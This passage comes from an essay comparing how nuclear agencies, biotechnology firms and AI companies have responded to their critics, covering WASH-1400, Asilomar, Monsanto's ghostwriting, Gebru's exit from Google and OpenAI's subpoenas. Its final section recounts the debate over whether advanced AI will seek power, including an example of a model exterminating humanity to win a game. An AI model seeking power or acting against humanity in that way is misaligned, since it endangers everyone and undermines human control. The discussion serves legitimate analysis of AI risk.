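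The AEC tried to keep the mock-up results quiet until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June the agency issued interim rules that limited the tubes to 2,300 degrees. Walker thinks it hurried mainly for political reasons, such as reassuring the boards that licensed plants.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, replied in July that the cooling systems were likely to fail. It later called the temperature limit too high and the computer models inadequate. Its first report contained no new data, but journalists could understand it. The AEC's own experts shared some of the group's doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, privately told the agency that his staff doubted the limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle.

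Local licensing hearings were a poor place to settle disputes over reactor safety. In one 1971 case, a board rejected 17 of 31 safety objections as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, and set only one for a hearing. Most of the rest challenged the AEC's cooling rules, which the board could only refer upwards. That December, another board said it lacked the information to license the Indian Point II reactor in New York.

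The AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utility companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists provided technical expertise. AEC employees made up the hearing board. Critics could cross-examine the AEC's and the manufacturers' witnesses, and they accused the agency of stifling a staff member who disagreed with it. The hearing ended in July 1973, and the AEC announced new cooling requirements that December.

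The citizens' groups got a detailed hearing on temperatures and computer models. Their larger complaint, that an agency promoting nuclear power could not be trusted to regulate it, was a matter for Congress. Even members of the atomic energy committee, which had long protected the AEC, became interested in breaking up the agency. Congress abolished it, and in 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over, with regulation as its only job.

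### WASH-1400 and the multiplication of probabilities

The AEC also could not show that a terrible accident was unlikely. Its 1957 study had estimated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. One AEC chairman called that study an "albatross around our necks" (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). In 1972 the agency recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of accidents as well as their consequences. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, supported the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

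The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in 1975, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. It combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the faults that could cause it. The probabilities multiply when several independent parts must all fail, and roughly add when any one of several rare faults would be enough.

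Suppose that a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year. Either of two relays can trigger it, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the relays are independent, both fail once in a million attempts (0.001 × 0.001). Suppose also that a backup prevents a meltdown in 99 of every 100 failed shutdowns. The expected rate of meltdowns is 1 × 0.000001 × 0.01, or one in 100 million years of operation. But suppose this calculation overlooked a manufacturing defect that disables both relays once in 10,000 attempts. With the defect included, the chance of a failed shutdown is about 0.000101, and the rate of meltdowns is about a hundred times higher, or about one in a million years.

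These numbers are invented, but a common defect did disable the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Real estimates differed by far more than a factor of a hundred. General Electric put the odds of a failed shutdown during a routine disturbance below one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called "nonsense". Experts in three countries put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Critics who found a shared defect could change a number in the tree, but those who thought that the industry hid its mistakes could not do so unless someone first expressed concealment as a failure rate. The method therefore favoured critics such as Henry Kendall, a physics professor who worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists. According to Gruss (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, he helped prepare a joint report with the Sierra Club arguing that the draft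 study seriously underestimated the hazards. But publishing probabilities also exposed the industry to criticism, because outsiders could show that a company's number was wrong.

Congressman Morris Udall also complained about the study, especially its executive summary, and in 1977 the new regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of failures with a common cause.

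They were harsher about the summary, which most of the public and policymakers read instead of the full study. The study had calculated delayed cancers, genetic defects and contaminated land as well as early deaths, but its summary did not adequately convey the full consequences of an accident, so people who read only the summary would have had too narrow an idea of the risk.

In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* presented the nuclear industry's complaint, drawing on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four.

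Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important sources of risk. The Lewis group had warned months earlier that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident, and this helped restore the study's reputation.

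The study had dealt less well with how operators behave during an accident. The Lewis group thought it too pessimistic about their ability to improvise, which operators had done during an emergency at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators' intervention made the accident worse. The accident supported the study's list of dangers, but one accident could not show whether its overall probabilities were right.

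### The Windscale Inquiry

Britain's state-owned nuclear fuel company wanted to build a plant at Windscale to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means separating out the uranium and plutonium. Environmental groups and local residents objected to the radioactive discharges and the spread of plutonium, and some doubted that the nuclear industry could be trusted. The environment secretary, Peter Shore, ordered a public inquiry.

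Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, described the procedure in 1978. The company first applied separately for the less contentious parts of its plans, including a plant for an older type of fuel, and obtained outline permission on 1 March 1977. Shore took over the main application on 25 March. Mr Justice Parker heard evidence from 14 June to 4 November with two expert advisers. One was Sir Edward Pochin, a radiobiologist who had chaired the international commission on radiation protection. Parker recommended approval early in 1978.

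In *Rationality and Ritual*, the sociologist Brian Wynne treats the inquiry as a ritual whose participants took the rules and scope of the debate for granted. Parker approached the decision much as a court would, by establishing facts. Many objectors were concerned instead with whether the organisations that would run and supervise the plant deserved their trust. On Wynne's analysis, the procedure could treat such a doubt only as a factual mistake, which evidence could correct, or as an emotion, which the judge could acknowledge without having to answer it.

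Suppose a resident says that the company would conceal a leak, and an expert replies that even a large leak would expose nobody to a dangerous dose. The reply may be true, but it does not address whether the company is honest. If the resident repeats the objection, it begins to look like fear. The engineer Chauncey Starr described opponents in similar terms in 1969, when he compared the dangers of different technologies and blamed nuclear experts' excessive caution for producing "nuclear hypochondriacs".

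In Parker's defence, an inquiry has to end in a decision, and an untrustworthy company can still be right about a radiation dose. But trustworthiness is partly a factual matter, since a judge can ask how quickly a company reported its earlier leaks or whether its past forecasts came true. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a later study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident, Wynne argued that whether people accept scientific advice depends mainly on how far they trust the institutions giving it. This is a reason to examine the distrust of the 1977 objectors instead of dismissing it as emotion, though it does not prove that they were right to distrust the company.

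### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The AEC promoted the nuclear industry, licensed it and wrote its safety limits. An AI company promotes its own products and writes its own safety policies, but it cannot license a competitor or set limits for the whole industry. A critic who persuades one AI company may therefore change only that company, whereas the AEC could change the rules for every reactor in the country. Congress could also end the AEC's conflict of interest by splitting up its functions, but it cannot separate a company from its interest in selling its products.

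The nuclear critics also had procedural rights that most critics of AI companies lack. They could cross-examine witnesses at the cooling hearings, and a licensing board could delay a reactor until its questions were answered. The AEC therefore had to deal with the Union of Concerned Scientists whether or not it respected the group, so its replies are poor evidence of whom it would have chosen to answer. Its treatment of Gofman and Tamplin is a closer parallel to the AI companies' choices, because it had more freedom in how to respond.

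Finally, radiation doses can be measured in a common unit, and the Academy's committee could draw on studies of people exposed to radiation, including survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI companies sometimes compare their testing with nuclear safety, but a committee asked to estimate deaths from loss of control over AI would have no similar record.

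## Biotechnology and its critics, from Asilomar to genetically modified crops

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They called the product recombinant DNA, and some feared that a laboratory might accidentally make a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss the hazards. The biologists were warning about their own work, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had spent the previous few years resisting other people's warnings about radiation. Raising the alarm themselves also allowed the biologists to choose which dangers the meeting would consider.

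### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain that they limited attendance so that people could speak frankly. They invited scientists whom the session chairs had picked, others who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. They did not ask government agencies to send official representatives. Of the 155 participants, 134 came from research, governmental and industrial institutions and 21 from the news media. The organisers taped the proceedings but asked the Academy to forbid copying the tapes.

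At the final session, an overwhelming majority of the participants agreed by show of hands that most of the research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
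| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened microbes | Copying DNA from mammals in bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air | Some work with genes that make a microbe more harmful |

The participants agreed to put off a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. They trusted biological barriers most, meaning bacteria too delicate to survive outside a laboratory and carriers of DNA that could multiply only in those bacteria.

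The statement openly acknowledged what its authors did not know. Little research existed on whether laboratory bacteria survived in nature, and molecular biologists, who did not usually study this, would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. The people best able to make recombinant DNA were therefore not the best qualified to judge what would happen if it escaped.

### What the programme left out

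The Asilomar programme covered five areas, four in laboratory science and one on ethical and legal concerns. None was about biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the opening that the meeting was not designed to deal with those subjects.

Berg later defended the narrow programme by arguing that medical uses in humans were still far off, while researchers needed rules for their laboratories at once. Molecular biologists could agree on containment measures such as gloves and airlocks in a few days because they knew the experiments. They had no special expertise in arms control, and diplomats had already negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force the following month. They also could not have settled by vote whether parents should alter their children's genes.

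The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this programme turned a question about the purposes of genetic engineering into a technical problem that molecular biologists could solve themselves. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, argues in *Remembering the Future* (2015) that the conference's reputation as a success strengthened the idea that scientists should decide which dangers of a new technology are real, leaving everyone else to respond afterwards.

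Wright's point about weapons later gained some support, because the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, secretly used genetic engineering in a weapons programme. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have prevented that. The organisers' motives are harder to read than those of a company defending a product, since the rules they proposed made their own work slower and more expensive. If the scientists served their own interests, they did so by choosing the subject rather than by playing down the hazards they discussed. Later experience suggested that those hazards were smaller than they had feared, and the American government relaxed its rules.

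### The Cambridge hearings

People outside the profession got a say in the summer of 1976, when Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought Harvard's plan to build a moderate-containment laboratory there before the city council. Scientists argued on both sides at the public hearings. The opponents included the Harvard biologists Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, a Nobel laureate.

The council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents who did not do such research, chaired by a man who ran a heating-oil business. The board studied the evidence for several months and in January 1977 recommended letting the work proceed under the federal guidelines, with additional local safeguards. The council passed these into law the next month.

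The board's conclusion was close to that of most molecular biologists, so giving residents standing changed who supervised the research more than whether it went ahead. The residents could insist on answers because their city could stop the work, and the eminent scientists on their side made it hard to dismiss them as ignorant. But the council had asked the board only about public health, so the residents' standing did not extend to the philosophical questions that the board said the controversy also raised.

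### Risk and ethics in European crop regulation

European regulators later made a similar division when companies wanted to grow genetically modified crops. A 1990 law required approval before anyone released a genetically modified organism into the environment. *How biotechnology regulation sets a risk/ethics boundary* (Levidow and Carr, 1997) argues that the disputes over risk that followed were really about what kind of farming people wanted. Critics said that biotechnology companies blamed plants' genes for problems caused by intensive monoculture (growing one crop over large areas) and would prolong those problems. Officials described their decisions as objective science.

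Suppose a farmer objects to a type of oilseed rape that survives a weedkiller. Risk assessors can investigate her concern that its pollen might make wild relatives survive the weedkiller too, but they have no way to measure her objection that the crop will make farmers dependent on one company's seed and chemicals. That objection goes to ethics advisers, who may ask whether the technique crosses a moral line or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. According to Levidow and Carr, this division encourages the public to defer to both groups of specialists and leaves the companies' choice of what to develop unexamined. The objection about dependence also had less legal force, because the 1990 law let authorities refuse a crop for endangering health or the environment but not for changing the structure of farming.

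Other policies may have made such objections even harder to place. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) notes that policymakers tended to associate medical biotechnology with ethics and agricultural biotechnology with environmental risk.

The boundary has a reasonable defence. A safety regulator has no democratic mandate to decide how large farms should be, and a company applying for approval needs to know what evidence would be enough. Elected politicians can deal with the rest. The European Union did this in 2015, when it allowed member states to ban the cultivation of modified crops for reasons such as agricultural policy or social and economic effects. This legislation gave the critics' wider objections legal force, but only after 25 years.

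### Substantial equivalence

Regulators also had to decide how to test a modified food. With a food additive, toxicologists usually find a dose that does animals no harm and divide it by 100 to set a safe daily intake for people. This is impossible for a staple food because animals can't eat enough of it. If soya made up 5% of the human diet, a hundredfold margin would require rats to eat five times their normal amount of food, all of it soya.

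In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommended another method, in which assessors compare the modified food with its conventional counterpart. If the two have similar levels of nutrients and known toxins, the modified food is "substantially equivalent" and assessors can concentrate on the differences. One early case was a soya bean with a bacterial gene that lets the plant survive the weedkiller glyphosate. British advisers considered a mouse study of the protein the gene produces, evidence that the protein breaks down quickly after people eat it, and measurements showing that known soya allergens had not increased.

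On 7 October 1999, *Nature* published a commentary by Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticising substantial equivalence. They objected that nobody had defined how similar two foods had to be to count as equivalent, and that the comparison had become an excuse for not requiring proper toxicity tests. They also pointed out that the soya used in the chemical comparison had not been sprayed with glyphosate, although the soya farmers sold would be. According to a news report republished by the IATP, an American farm policy institute, they called substantial equivalence "pseudo-scientific". Gieryn found scientists using such labels to defend their territory, but here critics used one against the authorities.

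Defenders of the method replied quickly, calling the commentary short-sighted and ill-informed (Porter, *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated*). Miller (1999), a former American drug regulator, wrote a day after it appeared that the three misunderstood the term and seemed unaware of existing standards. Other opponents, quoted in a second article on the IATP site, said that the same argument would apply to every conventionally bred crop, and that testing each one with every herbicide, pest and disease would leave everyone "drowning in toxicity tests". That is a fair objection to unlimited testing, but Millstone and his colleagues had a narrower complaint about soya. Testing beans sprayed with the one herbicide the company had designed them for would have been enough.

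A Greenpeace activist said that the commentary repeated what environmentalists had been saying all along, and that publication in *Nature* made it more credible. Officials from the OECD and Health Canada were among those who answered it. The journal's prestige probably helped the commentary get replies, though it may also have been easier to answer because it was more precise than a campaign leaflet. By 2003, international guidelines described substantial equivalence as a starting point for a safety assessment rather than an assessment in itself. Defenders of the concept said they had always used it that way, so it is hard to tell how much the critics influenced the guidelines.

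### Monsanto's internal documents

Monsanto's emails reveal more than public replies do about how a company decides what to do about its critics. The company developed the weedkiller Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, and sold crops that tolerate it. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, known as IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". People with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, sued Monsanto, and the lawsuits made its internal documents public in 2017.

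Two of the fullest accounts come from the company's opponents. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reviews the emails. Gillam worked at the time for US Right to Know, a group critical of the industry. The Democratic minority staff of the House Science Committee wrote the other account, *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018). Both quote the emails at length, so readers can often check their interpretations against the original wording.

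In February 2015 the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested a cheap way to publish a defence of glyphosate. Company staff would write parts of a paper, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had done this with a review published in 2000 under the names of Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. That review found no health risk to humans from Roundup.

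Another employee, David Saltmiras, wrote that he "ghost wrote" a 2015 review of animal studies whose lead author was the German toxicologist Helmut Greim. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replies that the paper named Saltmiras as a co-author and Monsanto employee. This is a good answer to the charge that he hid his role, but it does not show how much the other authors contributed.

The company had a weaker case over a set of papers published in 2016, in which supposedly independent experts disputed IARC's conclusion. According to the papers, no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission, but Krimsky and Gillam quote emails in which Heydens told the consultancy running the project which passages to keep or cut.

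One of the experts was John Acquavella, a retired Monsanto scientist whom the company still paid as a consultant. When Monsanto planned to leave his name off a conference poster, he wrote, "We call that ghost writing and it is unethical." Within three days Heydens called the episode a misunderstanding, and the company later listed Acquavella as an author. Monsanto thus quickly answered an insider whose cooperation it needed and changed its practice, at least on the poster.

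#### Scientists who disagreed

In 1999 Monsanto hired James Parry, a geneticist at Swansea University, to judge whether glyphosate damages DNA. He concluded that it could and suggested more studies, which the company did not want to fund. The House staff accuse Monsanto of trying to silence him, citing an email about how to "move Dr. Parry from his position". In context, the phrase refers to changing his opinion. Employees planned to send him more data, ask him to assess its quality and, if he changed his mind, perhaps use him as a spokesman. Scientists often try to persuade each other with data, but Heydens also wrote that Monsanto wanted to "find/develop someone" who was comfortable with glyphosate's record and could influence regulators, so the company was choosing its expert based on the conclusion it wanted.

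Monsanto worked less openly against Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French molecular biologist who in 2012 reported tumours and other harm in rats given Roundup or a maize that tolerates it. Monsanto employees encouraged other scientists to send critical letters to the journal and discussed how to hide the company's involvement. One of the employees, Saltmiras, listed the letters among his achievements for the year. The journal's editor, Wallace Hayes, had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto about a month before the study appeared. Hayes retracted the study in 2013 as inconclusive, but said that Monsanto had played no role in his decision and had not employed him at the time.

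The study still had serious weaknesses. Séralini had used small groups of rats from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the European Food Safety Authority had rejected his conclusions. Monsanto's secrecy was a reason to investigate the retraction, but it did not make his results more reliable.

Companies can also try to keep a critic away from the people making a decision. In October 2016 the pesticide manufacturers' association CropLife America complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Peter Infante, an epidemiologist on its glyphosate panel, was biased against industry. The agency removed him before the panel met in December, without explaining why. This was before Scott Pruitt took over the agency in February 2017, although the House staff link the decision to his leadership.

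Monsanto's public relations agency, FleishmanHillard, compiled lists of the company's supporters and opponents in 2016 and 2017 for a campaign to renew the European approval of glyphosate. *Report of Sidley Austin LLP Concerning Its Investigation on Behalf of Bayer* (Ludlow, Tagliaferri and Nauwelaerts, 2019) describes a colour code that ran from "strongly against", meaning "not moveable", to "active supporter". Other columns recorded each person's effect on the renewal, the strength of their voice, whom they influenced and who should approach them, but none of the main headings covered whether a critic was right. Mitchell and colleagues would have expected managers to rank people by power in this way.

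Monsanto kept lists of politicians and journalists as part of a lobbying campaign, and Bayer apologised for them in 2019. Ludlow and colleagues, lawyers whom Bayer had hired, found nothing illegal in the lists and point out that many organisations keep similar ones. The French data protection authority later disagreed in part and fined Monsanto €400,000, according to Bloomberg's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media*. The International Business Times reported that the authority accepted that companies may keep such lists but objected that Monsanto had not informed the people on them.

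#### The retraction of the 2000 review

The journal did not retract the review by Williams, Kroes and Munro until eight years after the emails became public. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor, said that nobody had complained to him directly until July 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The complaint came from Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes, who had found that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. Van den Berg's investigation took a month, and he retracted the paper late that year.

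His main reason was that Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the paper uncredited. He also objected that its authors had relied on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies when others existed. Nestle (2026) lists another concern from his notice, that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto.

According to Undark (2026), Bayer maintains that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the authors disclosed it by thanking Monsanto scientists in the acknowledgements. It also says that regulators around the world have made their own assessments and do not consider glyphosate carcinogenic. In 2017, New York Medical College, where Williams worked, found no evidence that he had broken its rule against putting his name to a ghostwritten paper.

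In July 2026, 66 toxicologists and other specialists called on the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have used them, and that later reviewers with access to them reached similar conclusions.

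This is a serious argument about glyphosate, but two of the later reviews they cite are the 2015 paper that Saltmiras said he ghostwrote and the 2016 paper from the expert panels. Greim also signed the editorial. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher of his 2015 review was by then investigating it and another glyphosate paper over claims of ghostwriting, which their authors deny. Assessments by regulators who examined the underlying data support the argument better. The EPA has concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in people, and it told The New Lede that its next assessment would not rely on the retracted paper.

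The EPA and IARC disagree partly because IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, while the EPA assesses risk, which also depends on how much of the substance people encounter. Monsanto's conduct cannot show which agency judged the evidence better, but it does mean that regulators and journalists who counted the 2000 review as independent support for Roundup were giving it too much weight.

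### Food safety and the other objections

Whether glyphosate causes cancer is also a different question from whether genetically modified food is safe to eat. In 2016 a National Academies committee reviewed the research on the crops and found no substantiated evidence that food from them was less safe than other food. Among other evidence, it compared trends in cancer and other diseases in North America, where people had eaten such food for about twenty years, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of it. The comparison could have missed a small effect but would probably have revealed a large one. Companies were largely right about food safety and had good grounds for rejecting claims that the food was poisonous.

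The regulations may have encouraged critics to claim that the crops were dangerous. If authorities can refuse a crop only because it is dangerous, an opponent who mainly dislikes corporate control of farming has a reason to argue about danger instead. When the evidence for danger turns out to be weak, the complaint about corporate control loses credibility too, although nobody has answered it. Critics of AI companies could be similarly tempted to change their arguments if companies reply only to objections they can test.

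The finding on food left other objections open, including herbicide use. According to the House staff, Americans used 11 million pounds of glyphosate in 1987 and nearly 300 million in 2016. Much of the increase followed the introduction of crops that tolerate glyphosate. It replaced some weedkillers that were more toxic, but heavy use also favoured weeds that survive it. The National Academies' committee considered these resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

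A farmer could accept every finding about food safety and still object to seed patents and to the market power of seed companies. Monsanto's patents let it stop farmers from replanting seed from their own harvest, and the US Supreme Court upheld this in 2013. Bayer later bought Monsanto for $63 billion, which gave one company more than a quarter of the world market for seeds and pesticides, according to a teaching case from Auburn University.

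American officials used their answer about the safety of genetically modified food to settle the separate question of consent. The Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that modified foods needed no special label because, as a class, they did not differ from other foods in any meaningful way. Shoppers who objected to how companies produced the food, or to the companies themselves, therefore could not easily avoid it. Congress passed a law requiring disclosure in 2016, two months after a National Academies committee had declared the food as safe as any other.

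## How AI companies portray critics as outside serious debate

Monsanto's emails recorded how its employees discussed critics in private. Most of the evidence about AI companies comes from what their executives publish, along with some court papers and interviews with staff. It shows several ways the companies treat critics as people who do not belong in the discussion. Outsiders have used some of the same methods against the companies.

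### Religion and science fiction

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates, which he thought could be only a year or two away. Before describing the dangers, he sets out rules for discussing them, the first of which is to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for both the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a political backlash certain.

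Later in the essay, Amodei responds to the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. The argument goes that developers train a model on many tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs, and power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns either to want power or to reason its way towards it whatever the task, and eventually seeks it in the real world at humanity's expense. Amodei replies that people have mistaken a vague conceptual argument for proof. He adds that "people who don't build AI systems every day" badly misjudge how easily a neat story about AI can turn out to be wrong.

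The contrast with religion resembles the one in Tyndall's lectures, but Tyndall and Amodei praised different kinds of knowledge, each favouring the kind his own side had. When Tyndall compared scientists with mechanics, he ranked theorists above practical men, whereas Amodei ranks people who build things above people who theorise about them.

Amodei does give a reason for distrusting the argument about power. He says it assumes a model "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", but Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

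Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of the argument, denies that it assumes this. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his explanation in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. People talk about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips because the example is simple. Suppose instead that a system gives each action two points for every paperclip it expects the action to produce, three for every staple and a thousand for every giant clock. More metal and energy would still raise the score, so the system would have the same reason to take them.

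Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference. However, the system he describes still maximises a single total, and Amodei also doubts that models pursue their goals so cleanly. Mowshowitz accepts that present models are psychologically complicated but expects the complications to fall away as models improve. He also thinks that a system guided by virtues or rules would find power useful. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether evidence from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, and daily experience of building AI systems is only of limited help in answering that.

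Mowshowitz thinks the essay is good in many respects and concedes that some campaigners have overreached. But he calls "doomerism" a slur and argues that any plain description of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction. Amodei's own essay opens with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that Amodei can deny having misrepresented anyone because he never specifies which critics he means. Amodei does name an opponent on the other side, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun in a footnote as an example of someone who thinks AI could not turn dangerous unprompted.

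Other companies have been more direct. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* names Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, and criticises their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables and for offering no theory that data could refute. This criticism is at least as dismissive as Amodei's remarks, but readers can check it against the book. The demand for a refutable theory is Popper's test for science. A confident prediction that far more capable models will be safe also fails that test, since no experiment on present models could refute it.

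Amodei accepts a moderate form of the pessimists' concern. He writes that models behave in strange and unpredictable ways, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and some destructive, and that the combination could endanger humanity in a capable enough system. One of his examples is a model that decides it is playing a video game and must exterminate everyone to win. He considers misalignment a real risk, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. He therefore treats loss of control as a serious subject while excluding the most pessimistic of the people who raised it from serious debate.

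He treats other objections more briefly. In a footnote, he calls concern about AI's water use misguided because the amount "is not significant", but he gives no figures. He is even-handed about religious language, though, and in another footnote he rejects prophecies of salvation through AI as well as prophecies of doom.

### Research standards

A company can also reject criticism as poor research. Google did this in 2020 with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, the linguist Emily Bender and others, including Google colleagues. The paper warned that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from more web text than anyone can check, and that readers mistake the models' fluent prose for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together according to probability, without regard to their meaning.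 Google was building such models and already used them in its search engine.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, gave the company's account in an email to staff that he made public. He wrote that Google required two weeks for internal review, but the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline. The reviewers thought it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. According to Dean, she wrote that she would leave if Google did not meet them, and Google accepted her resignation.

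Gebru said that Google had fired her. In her account, the paper had already passed internal approval when managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. They would not tell her who had objected. She had offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused her conditions, but Google ended her employment immediately. Her manager's message cited an email to colleagues in which Gebru had criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities.

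The two accounts agree on much of the sequence of events, and whether Gebru resigned depends on how one reads a conditional offer. The dispute over standards is easier to assess. Colleagues who defended her said that nearly half of papers reached Google's reviewers with a day's notice or less, so the two-week rule was a weak reason for stopping this one. Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant work, but authors can add missing references without withdrawing a paper. Outside reviewers accepted it for a conference, which published it in March 2021. Reuters also reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. This suggests that Google was judging more than the quality of the research, though it doesn't show that every claim in the paper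 was correct.

### Motives and funding

In August 2025, as Nathan Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode was also working on SB 53, a Californian bill that required developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

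OpenAI sent the subpoena as part of its defense against Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing over the restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the brief and Encode's failure to fully disclose its funding raised legitimate questions about whether the group was working with OpenAI's competitors. He described subpoenas as a routine way to find out. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the bill was still being debated.

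Kwon published the nine requests, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them with hostile commentary. Most concern Musk, Meta or a competing bid for OpenAI, which fits Kwon's explanation. But one covers all documents about OpenAI's governance, and another covers all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they involve Musk. Kwon answered that lawyers customarily ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for the SB 53 campaign. OpenAI could have learned that by asking about funding, without requesting Calvin's private messages about the bill.

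Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. He wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said the subpoena in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon justified it partly by describing the Midas Project as suddenly formed. Futurism quotes Johnston's reply that the group was 19 months old and had criticised Musk's AI company more harshly than OpenAI. The group was founded close to the time of Musk's first lawsuit, in early 2024, but that is not evidence that Musk funded it. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had turned his group down because of news coverage of the case.

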